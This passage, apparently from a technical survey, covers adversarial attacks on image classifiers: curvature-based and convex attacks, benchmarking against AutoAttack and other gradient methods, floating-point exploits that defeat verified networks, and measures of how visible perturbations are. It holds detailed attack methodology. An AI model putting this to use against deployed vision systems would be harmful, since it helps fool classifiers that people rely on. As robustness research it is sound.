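A different convex method does return attacks, for networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a bound on the network's curvature, which is how fast its gradient can change. For a fixed wrong class, let K be an upper bound on the eigenvalues of g's matrix of second derivatives, valid for every input.

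For an ℓ2 budget ε and any multiplier η ≥ 0, every image within the budget satisfies

g(x) ≤ g(x) + (η/2)(ε² − ‖x − x⁰‖²),

because the added term isn't negative. Maximising the right-hand side over all x therefore gives an upper bound on g within the budget. If η is at least K, the quadratic term outweighs the network's curvature, the right-hand side is concave, and gradient ascent can find its maximum. The method then looks for the η ≥ K with the lowest bound. If the maximising image lies exactly at distance ε, the added term is zero and the bound equals the image's real score. The image is then the strongest possible attack for that class.

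In a one-pixel example, the perturbation t has a budget of 0.5, and g = −0.6 + t + t²/2, which has a true curvature of 1. With a curvature bound of K = 1, the best multiplier is η = 3, which gives t = 0.5 and g = 0.025, a provably optimal attack. But if the only known curvature bound is K = 10, η has to be at least 10. The method then returns t = 0.11, where g = −0.48, and an upper bound of 0.71 on g. It misses the adversarial example because its curvature bound is too high.

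A similar dual handles the minimum-distance problem. If its solution lies on the decision boundary, no other boundary point is closer. Singla and Feizi counted how often each proof worked on MNIST networks with sigmoid activations, using a budget of 0.5 for the first problem. They also trained versions of the networks with a penalty on the curvature bound:

| Layers | Curvature penalty | Accuracy | Strongest attack proved | Closest boundary point proved |
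|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 | Yes | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | No | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | Yes | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | No | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | Yes | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

The figures in the fourth column, which the paper calls "attack success", count proofs of optimality rather than changed labels. The strongest perturbation within the budget may leave the label unchanged, and then the proof certifies the image against that class. The experiments targeted only the class with the second-highest score, so ruling out every wrong class would take nine runs per image. The optimisation also leaves out the pixel box, so an optimal perturbation may produce invalid pixel values.

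The method depends heavily on the training penalty. For networks with more than two layers, Singla and Feizi compute K from products of weight-matrix norms, and this bound becomes much too large as depth increases. The penalty keeps the bound small but lowers the four-layer network's accuracy by three percentage points. PGD can probably attack a network with such low curvature well too, so the method's main benefit is the proof.

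The attack doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps at every kink. For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi developed a separate certificate that replaces the score difference with a quadratic bound.

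## Comparing attack strength with gradient-based methods

Few convex attacks come with a proof that the perturbation they found is the strongest. Evaluators judge the rest by comparing them with gradient-based attacks, and the result depends heavily on how well the evaluators run the gradient-based attacks.

### A fair comparison

1. Give every attack the same model, test images, norm, budget ε and pixel box.
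2. Run the cheap attacks first, with several restarts and an objective based on g.
3. Run the convex attack on the images that survive, and give a gradient-based attack the same extra time on the same images.
4. Count a success only if the stored image satisfies the budget and the pixel box, and the deployed model mislabels it in a forward pass in its usual arithmetic.
5. Report the robust accuracy left by the cheap attacks alone and by all the attacks together.
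6. Next to these figures, give the compute, including time spent on failures, and the certified share as a lower bound.

The extra gradient-based run shows whether the convex program found something new or the earlier attacks simply stopped too soon.

Papers often report what share of the images missed by PGD their attack can break. A figure of 30% can mean very different things, as three invented networks with 1,000 test images each show:

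| Network | Images given to the convex attack | Number | Broken | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All survivors of one PGD run | 600 | 180 | 60% | 42% |
| B | All survivors of one PGD run | 50 | 15 | 5% | 3.5% |
| C | Survivors of AutoAttack that a verifier couldn't certify | 20 | 6 | 60% | 59.4% |

Even the large drop for network A may have little to do with convexity. If PGD with 100 restarts would have found adversarial examples for 170 of the same 180 images, the convex attack adds only one percentage point to the drop.

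Published results vary as widely. The semidefinite attack's 30.5% would mean a drop of almost ten points, while BaB-Attack broke 43% of the hard instances on one MNIST network, which was a drop of only 0.2 points.

### AutoAttack

The usual baseline comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

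- Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps;
- APGD on a rescaled version of g, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores;
- FAB, aimed at the same nine classes;
- Square, the random search that uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the run. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective, it halves the step size and returns to the best input so far. It does the same if neither the step size nor the best objective value has changed since the last check. The attack therefore searches widely at first and then more closely around its best result.

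Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic defences, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) states that AutoAttack remains the standard tool behind RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models.

Combining the attacks is useful because each can fail badly on its own. Compared with the best single attack on the same model, APGD on cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by up to 89 percentage points, Square by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59. APGD aimed at specific classes overestimated it by less than 12 points in the worst case.

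### Margin losses and surrogate losses

Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss: it stands in for the quantity the attacker cares about, which is whether the label changes. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that maximising it can select the wrong image even when the optimiser works perfectly. Their argument is easy to see with ten classes and two possible perturbed images:

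| Image | Probability of the correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Label changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | No |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Yes |

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so an attack that maximizes it returns the first image. An attack that maximizes g returns the second, because g is above zero only for that image.

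Robey and colleagues also prove that an adversarial example exists if and only if the largest value of g over all allowed perturbations and wrong classes is above zero, in which case the maximiser is an adversarial example. This holds for any classifier, but only for the global maximum. Gradient ascent on g can still get stuck, as PGD does in the two-neuron network.

AutoAttack's rescaled objective is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the network's raw scores. Its untargeted form divides g by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant changes cross-entropy but not DLR. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with g and 48.53% with DLR.

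Switching from cross-entropy to g lowered robust accuracy by 4.5 points on average, a larger reduction than BaB-Attack achieved on any network. If a convex attack on g beats PGD on cross-entropy, the choice of objective may explain its entire lead.

A simple optimiser with the right objective nearly matches AutoAttack. Robey and colleagues ran 30 steps of a standard optimiser for each wrong class and kept the result with the highest g. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy under this attack was only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack. APGD with class targets and the same number of steps did equally well or slightly better.

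### Minimum-norm attacks

Convex attacks that look for the closest adversarial example need a different baseline. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, designed a gradient-based attack for this problem. With z for the perturbation, the attack balances two terms:

‖z‖ + λ · log(1 + e^(−g(x⁰ + z))).

The second term is large while the correct class has a clear lead. The Carlini–Wagner attack solves a complete optimisation problem for each weight λ that it tries. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) changes z and λ together:

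1. Take a gradient step on z that reduces the second term.
2. Apply a proximal step, which shrinks the perturbation in the chosen norm.
3. Adjust λ, raising it while the network still classifies the image correctly.

The proximal step is a small convex program. For the ℓ1 norm and a shrinkage of t, it minimises ½‖u − z‖² + t‖u‖₁ over u. The solution sets entries of z with magnitude below t to zero and moves the rest towards zero by t, so the attack changes few pixels.

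Although λ is a dual variable, it doesn't provide a certificate, because a dual bound would require the global minimum over z for a fixed λ, and gradient steps aren't guaranteed to find it.

### How the baselines rank

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack's optimality score measures how close its curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget comes to the curve obtained by picking the best attack for each image. A score of 100% means that the two curves are the same.

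On CIFAR-10, APGD scored highest for the ℓ∞ norm, with 97.6%, and PDPGD scored highest for ℓ1, with 93.2%. For ℓ2, APGD tied at 92.9% with DDN, an attack that adjusts the perturbation's length and direction separately. The Foolbox library's version of DeepFool, a common baseline in early papers on convex attacks, scored only 46.8% for ℓ∞ and 40.6% for ℓ2.

Implementations of the same attack can differ in strength. The original APGD for ℓ1 scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART used five random starts instead of one and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, one library's APGD scored 97% with its default DLR loss, while the original code scored 39.1% with cross-entropy. A comparison should therefore state the implementation, the loss and the number of restarts.

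More recently, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built combinations of minimum-norm attacks, including PDPGD and a minimum-norm version of APGD. They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, the results at AutoAttack's usual budgets were:

| Norm | Models on which the combination matched or beat AutoAttack | Mean change in robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
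|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The ℓ2 result matters most for convex attacks, since many of them use that norm. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 20.3%, and the new combination reduced it to 15.5%. A convex attack that lowers ℓ2 robust accuracy two points further than AutoAttack might therefore still be weaker than current gradient-based attacks, though AutoAttack remains hard to beat for ℓ∞.

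Compute is harder to compare because AutoAttack's use of it varies by model. For ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image on the 13 models, because it runs its later attacks only on images where the earlier ones failed. It therefore needs the most passes on robust models, where an evaluator is also most likely to consider a convex attack.

Scionis and colleagues also found that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the rankings as the ℓ2 budget varied. An attack that looks strong at one ε should therefore be compared at several values.

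### Signs that a gradient-based attack failed

When a gradient-based attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed it. Several checks help tell these apart.

A large change in robust accuracy after switching the attack's loss suggests that the search with the weaker loss failed. On one CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested, robust accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss and zero under targeted APGD with the DLR loss. Dividing the scores by a constant, as in the earlier comparison of PGD with FAB, is a similar check for a failed search.

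It is also suspicious when a gradient-free attack outperforms gradient-based ones. On another CIFAR-10 defence, Square lowered robust accuracy to 20.44%, while the best of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered it only to 32.34% and FAB broke no images.

Adversarial examples made for another network can expose the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of minimising cross-entropy. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56%. But examples made on a conventionally trained network with the same architecture still fooled the new one. The new network's gradients were smaller and changed direction erratically, so PGD had trouble finding adversarial examples that still existed.

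Two further checks need no second model. If extra steps or restarts keep lowering robust accuracy, the attack hasn't converged. And if the perturbation size is unlimited, the attack should succeed on every image. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only 38.3% of CIFAR-10 images for the ℓ2 norm, which is a sign of a faulty implementation or setup.

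An evaluator who finds one of these signs should first change the loss, add the Square attack and try transferred examples. These remedies take much less work than a convex program. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their combinations don't reliably test defences that obscure gradients, because all the attacks they combine rely on gradients.

### When a convex attack is worth its cost

If u of N test images are neither successfully attacked nor certified robust, further attacks can lower the measured robust accuracy by at most u/N.

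One MNIST network in the AutoAttack tests had a robust accuracy of 96.38% and a certified accuracy of 93.32%, as reported by its developers, which left about 306 of the 10,000 test images undecided. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy to 93.96%, leaving about 64 undecided. At an hour per image, a convex attack could take 64 hours on these and lower robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. The best gradient-based attack alone lowered robust accuracy only to 94.88%, while Square, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 93.97%.

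A convex attack is more promising when many images remain undecided on a small ReLU network, especially if the gradient search still shows signs of failure after trying remedies that need less computation. Unlike the gradient, a relaxation accounts for neurons that are off at the current point but could turn on within the perturbation budget. A convex method can also be worthwhile for a few images if the evaluator needs proof that an adversarial example is the closest one, which gradient-based attacks do not provide.

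A wide gap between the share of inputs that withstand gradient-based attacks and the share certified as robust doesn't alone justify the extra computation of a relaxation-based attack. On large networks, the certified share is often low because the relaxation is loose, and a loose relaxation also produces less reliable candidate adversarial examples.

### Large networks and access to the weights

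Reusing weights in convolutional layers doesn't make the relaxation small, because each position in the image still has its own neuron, with its own input range and inequalities. For a semidefinite program, the pixels alone can be too many. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, so the program's matrix variable has over 11 billion distinct entries before any neurons are included. Storing them in double precision takes about 91 gigabytes.

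Computation increases with the number of classes. A relaxation that handles one wrong class at a time requires solving 999 convex programs for each ImageNet image. Attackers can limit themselves to the highest-scoring classes, as AutoAttack does, but a certificate has to cover every wrong class.

The region attack of Croce and colleagues avoids much of this by searching one linear region at a time. It handles convolutions, skip connections, batch normalisation and pooling, all of which are linear within a region. The whole network must still fit in GPU memory.

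Vision transformers don't have such linear regions. Their attention layers multiply activations by each other and apply softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into weights. Relaxing a product introduces an error that grows with both input ranges. If a and b lie in intervals of widths p and q, even the tightest convex relaxation of ab can be off by pq/4. An attention layer adds up many such products. Even so, α,β-CROWN certified most of the transformer problems in the 2026 verification competition.

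Convex relaxations need every weight and bias, and a mathematical description of any preprocessing. PGD, DeepFool and FAB need only scores and gradients, and Square needs only scores. An attacker who can't see the weights could solve the convex program on a substitute network and try the resulting image on the target. This can succeed, but a certificate for the substitute doesn't apply to the target.

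### Floating-point error

Solvers and classifiers both round their calculations, and the order of operations affects the result. In single precision, a computer working from left to right gets 0 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, because it can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, while it gets 1 for 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. A GPU may add the terms of a layer in a different order from a CPU, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores.

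Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to find adversarial images where an exact verifier had certified that none existed:

1. Dim a test image until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Ask the solver for the allowed perturbation that brings the network closest to a wrong label.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches until rounding error changes the deployed network's label.

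Each of five ways of computing the convolutions on CPUs and GPUs was treated as a separate target, because an image that fools the classifier with one may not fool it with another.

Attacks can succeed on ordinary test images. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) used the network's local linear function to find the direction of the decision boundary. They placed a perturbation at the certified radius and tried nearby floating-point numbers. The attack succeeded on up to 15% of images for an MNIST neural network when they measured the perturbation's length in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the length, success rates were lower but still above zero.

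Subtracting a small safety margin from the certified radius doesn't solve the problem, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues still found attacks within some radii after reducing them by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step.

Even with careful rounding, a verifier's bounds may not hold for the deployed model. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounds that are correct for the ideal network can fail for the values a computer calculates. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested failed to detect it. This is a serious risk when verifying a network from an untrusted source. In an ordinary evaluation at a fixed ε, rounding matters mainly for images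 whose worst-case g is very close to zero.

Rounding can also invalidate an attack, but this is easier to fix. Minimum-distance programs return points on the decision boundary, where a rounding error can restore the correct label, so the attacker should step slightly past the boundary, as DeepFool and FAB do. Saving an image with 256 brightness levels can also push it over the budget. For example, ε = 0.3 equals 76.5 levels, so rounding a change of 76.5 up to 77 exceeds the budget. Rounding each pixel towards its original value keeps the image within the budget, but the attacker then has to run the saved image through the deployed model again, because the rounding may have undone the attack.

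## Measuring how visible the perturbations are

People may notice a small perturbation and miss a larger one, so an evaluator has to measure both the perturbation's size in a stated norm and how often people notice it. A convex program controls only the size. Whether limiting the size makes the change harder to see depends on how well the norm and the other constraints match human vision.

### How the norm shapes the change

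The same gradient leads to very different pixel changes under different norms. Take a patch of nine mid-grey pixels on which g is linear and the correct class leads by 0.6. The gradient below is in thousandths per brightness level. The other columns show the smallest perturbation in each norm that closes the gap, in brightness levels on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Row of pixels | Gradient | ℓ∞ solution | ℓ2 solution | ℓ1 solution |
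|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | +2, −3, +1 | +25, −25, +25 | +12, −18, +6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Middle | −2, +8, +3 | −25, +25, +25 | −12, +48, +18 | 0, +75, 0 |
| Bottom | +1, −2, +2 | +25, −25, +25 | +6, −12, +12 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each solution is the smallest in its own norm:

| Solution | Largest change | ℓ2 length | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 25 | 75 | 225 |
| ℓ2 | 48 | 60 | 144 |
| ℓ1 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

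On a full image, the ℓ∞ solution adds equally strong noise everywhere, including flat areas such as sky, while the ℓ1 solution makes a few bright or dark specks. The ℓ2 solution changes every pixel but makes the largest changes to those that affect the score most. None of the three norms depends on where the changes are, so moving them from a busy texture to a face leaves the norm the same.

### Adding constraints to the program

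An attacker can add any convex constraint to a convex program. In addition to the pixel box, the attacker could cap each pixel's change, set a stricter limit for one region, or limit how much the changes to neighbouring pixels may differ.

Each constraint usually makes the perturbation larger in other respects. If the ℓ1 program above also limits each pixel's change to 60 levels, the centre pixel changes by 60 and a pixel with gradient 3 changes by 40, so the total change rises from 75 to 100. If a constraint keeps the centre pixel fixed in the ℓ∞ program, the other eight must each change by 37.5 levels instead of 25.

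Gradient-based attacks can satisfy the same constraints by projecting onto the nearest allowed point after each step. Finding that point is a small convex program. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used such a projection to add a per-value cap to three ℓ1 attacks. For each attack and model, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's successes.

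In all 18 settings with standard models, a cap of 32 levels or less was enough. The median setting kept 97% of the successes and reduced the largest change by 80%. The selection rule required keeping at least 95%, so the tightness of the caps is more informative than the 97%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, an ℓ1 version of APGD fooled the network on 85% of images with a cap of four levels, compared with 89% without a cap.

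Two perturbations with the same ℓ1 size can therefore look quite different. When Shirian and colleagues matched the ℓ1 sizes image by image on that network, the median largest change was about 117 levels without the cap and four with it.

The attack has to enforce the cap while it searches. On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16 levels, two attacks that enforced it during the search each succeeded on about 92% of images. When the same attacks ran without the cap and their finished perturbations were clipped to it, the success rate fell to 47% for one and 4% for the other. Results also varied more among adversarially trained models. On two transformers trained for ℓ∞ robustness, APGD lost more than 5% of its successes under every cap tested.

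### Few-pixel and patch attacks

Some limits on the size of a perturbation aren't convex. For example, if an attacker may change only one pixel, the average of two allowed images usually has two changed pixels. The simplest convex substitute for a limit of k pixels is an ℓ1 limit of k, which allows every k-pixel change because no pixel can change by more than 1.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, describe the smallest convex set that contains every image differing from the original in at most k pixels. For a greyscale image, they measure each pixel's change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction and require the shares to sum to at most k. A pixel with value 0.2 can fall by 0.2 or rise by 0.8, so falling by 0.1 uses half a share and rising by 0.1 uses an eighth. Computing bounds over this set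 made the leading few-pixel verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

For a linear model, this substitute is exact, because some optimal solution changes at most k pixels. For a real network, the solution may spread tiny changes over the whole image. An attacker would then have to round it to k pixels and test the result.

Patch attacks limit the change to one or more regions. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide the image into fixed groups of pixels. The attacker may choose k groups and change each by up to ε in ℓ2 norm. Representing this choice exactly requires an on/off variable for every group, so they compare three convex substitutes.

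Suppose g is linear, k is 1, and the gradient has ℓ2 lengths of 5, 3 and 1 on three groups. The best real patch changes the first group and raises g by 5ε. The table shows how far each substitute overestimates this gain, next to the paper's own measurements:

| Substitute | Constraint | Overestimate in the example | Measured increase in the optimum | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-group | Every group may change by ε | 80% | 92.82% | 70% |
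| ℓ2 | The whole image may change by kε | 18% | 20.76% | 70% |
| Group-lasso | The groups' ℓ2 lengths sum to at most kε | 0% | 0.34% | 91% |

The measured increases are averages over 50 MNIST images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, with ε = 0.1 and a network of two ten-neuron layers. The baseline is a semidefinite program that keeps the on/off choice of groups but relaxes the ReLUs. On the same network, the baseline took 23 seconds per image, and the group-lasso version took 0.06 seconds.

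The last column covers 100 full-size MNIST images and an adversarially trained network with two layers of 20 neurons, for one target class per image. The best older verifier certified 70% of these images. The older methods allow changes across the whole image, so part of the group-lasso program's advantage comes from certifying against a weaker attacker. On a larger network with standard training, two of the older methods certified 84% and the group-lasso program certified 69%.

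Group-lasso's weakness is that it lets one group use the whole budget when k is above 1. With k = 2 in the example, the best real attack gains 8ε, but group-lasso allows a gain of 10ε and the full-group constraint allows 9ε. Imposing both constraints gives exactly 8ε and keeps the program convex. Nakagawa and colleagues tested the two constraints only separately.

The paper uses its program as a verifier, but also extracts images from the solutions. The changes in these images were concentrated on the digit, and in one case they began to form the target digit. The paper doesn't report whether the real network mislabelled the images. The fixed grid is another limitation, because a real sticker can overlap several of its groups.

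### What people notice

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether any norm matches human vision. Participants increased a perturbation step by step until the image looked just noticeably different from the original. If a norm measured visibility, all the just-noticeable perturbations of an image would have the same size in that norm.

Neither the ℓ1 norm nor the ℓ∞ norm measured visibility consistently in the data from the 42 participants who passed the attention checks. On a picture of a panda, the median ℓ1 size at which people noticed a perturbation was 1,068,581 brightness levels for FGSM and 8,928 for a change to 96 scattered pixels, a factor of 120. On a picture of a cat, the ℓ∞ size at which people noticed a change was 12 levels for a large square and 35 for a small rectangle.

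A further comparison shows that no pixel norm measures visibility. Two perturbations each changed 288 red values in a cat picture, so they were equal in every such norm when the changes were the same size. The median participant noticed changes scattered over the picture once they reached 62 levels, but noticed changes around the cat's eyes at 37.

Sen and colleagues found that the 3-norm, the cube root of the summed cubes of the absolute changes, was the least inaccurate measure, though it still varied widely. It is convex, so an attacker could use it as a budget. With a linear model, a pixel with four times the gradient of another would then change twice as much, a ratio between those of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 solutions.

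Norms are more useful for comparing perturbations of the same kind. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been altered. They did poorly at the smallest ℓ∞ budgets, recognised most altered images at 4/255, and were right more than 80% of the time at 8/255, a standard budget for CIFAR-10. The FGSM result for the panda fits these results, since its total change of 1,068,581 levels averages about four levels for each of the image's 268,203 colour values.

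How visible a perturbation is depends on the attack as well as the budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on vision-language models at an ℓ∞ budget of 16 levels. Participants flagged 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from the other two. These figures are relative, because all 40 images were altered and each participant had to pick exactly 20. In a separate test that included clean images, people identified 42% of one attack's images at 16 levels and 27.4% at eight.

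Confining a change to a patch doesn't determine how visible it is either. *IAP* (2025) reports a study in which 28 people with a machine-learning background picked out the altered image in 94.5% of pairs for a baseline patch attack, but in only 4.2% for one designed to be hard to see.

### Perceptual metrics

Human studies are slow, so many papers use automatic measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the internal activations that two images produce in a trained network, and a lower value means greater similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes attacks that limit LPIPS instead of a pixel norm. Such a limit generally isn't convex in the pixels, because it depends on a neural network. A convex attack would therefore have to approximate both the limit and the classifier.

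These measures respond to the budget. For attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, *RAID* (2025) gives these averages:

| ℓ∞ budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

LPIPS values are hard to translate into visibility. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured an average LPIPS of 0.067 for attacks at 8/255. A high-quality JPEG copy scored 0.006, but cropping two pixels and resizing the image, which few people would see as damage, scored 0.074, slightly higher than the attacks.

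Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human scores for adversarial images in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* because pixel norms don't correlate with people's judgments. SSIM and distances between network activations also failed to match human ratings in a test by Sen and colleagues.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate images from six attacks that change colours or regenerate the picture with a diffusion model. People could tell the images from real ones for all six attacks. The best of 15 measures computed on individual images rarely correlated above 0.3 with the ratings, and a score combining several other measures ranked the most visible attack first for quality. These attacks don't limit the norm of the perturbation, so the measures may do better on small pixel changes.

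### Are convex attacks less visible?

The most direct claim comes from Awasthi and colleagues, who wrote that their semidefinite attack often made sparser, more targeted changes than PGD. They based this on visual inspection of a few MNIST digits. The paper shows six examples at a budget of 0.3, but in three of them the PGD attack failed, so those three don't compare two adversarial examples.

They didn't count changed pixels, report ℓ1 or ℓ2 sizes, or ask other people to judge the images. Nothing in their program favors leaving a pixel unchanged, since it limits the perturbation only through the ℓ∞ budget. The perturbations could still be sparser, as they appear, but that would need an explanation. A proper test would take images on which both attacks succeeded, mix in clean ones to measure false alarms, and show them to people who don't know which attack made which image.

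Other papers report smaller norms. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Generation of Low Distortion Adversarial Attacks via Convex Programming*, look for the closest image that a ReLU network assigns to a chosen wrong class:

1. Record which neurons are on at the current image.
2. Treat the network as linear with those neurons on, and solve a convex program for the closest image in the target class. A penalty with weight λ discourages large moves from the current image.
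3. Check which neurons are on at the solution. If the pattern is unchanged, the linear model is exact there and the attack has succeeded.
4. Otherwise, repeat from the new image. If the pattern never settles, start again with a larger λ.

They attacked a small fully connected network with all nine wrong classes for each of 500 images per dataset. Both their attack and Carlini–Wagner always succeeded. The average ℓ∞ sizes, converted to brightness levels, were:

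| Dataset and target class | Convex attack | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, easiest class | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, average class | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| MNIST, average class | 29.1 | 29.8 |

The 18% reduction for the average CIFAR-10 class is less than one brightness level, and the improvement for the ℓ2 norm was only about 0.5%. The paper doesn't test whether anyone can see the difference. But the convex attack measured this network's robustness more precisely, which is useful in an evaluation even if both sets of images look the same.

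### Rounding to 256 levels

Ordinary image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Whole-number constraints aren't convex, so convex attacks solve for continuous values and round afterwards. If a minimum-ℓ2 attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.4 levels, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.087 (with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1), and rounding restores the original image.

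The smallest average in the table above, 0.9 levels, is impossible for stored 8-bit images, because two different images are at least one level apart in the ℓ∞ norm. At least some of the measured perturbations must have been unrounded.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* for the claim that rounding rarely affects success, but that paper makes the claim about FGSM at a budget of 0.1, or 25 levels, and warns that rounding can't be ignored for much smaller changes. Its own success rates count only rounded images. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) studied the effect of rounding by analysing 35 attack methods and testing 20 open-source tools.

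As with floating-point error, the remedy is to step slightly past the decision boundary. Rounding moves each pixel by at most half a level, so in a linear model it lowers g by at most half the sum of the absolute gradient entries, with the gradient measured per level. In the nine-pixel example this bound is 0.012, so a program that requires g to be just above 0.012 gives an image that stays past the boundary after rounding. In a deep network, the gradient can change between the original image and the perturbed one, so this margin may not be enough. If the rounded image fails, the attacker can try changing pixels one at a time by one level, and should then measure the norm again on the image that works.
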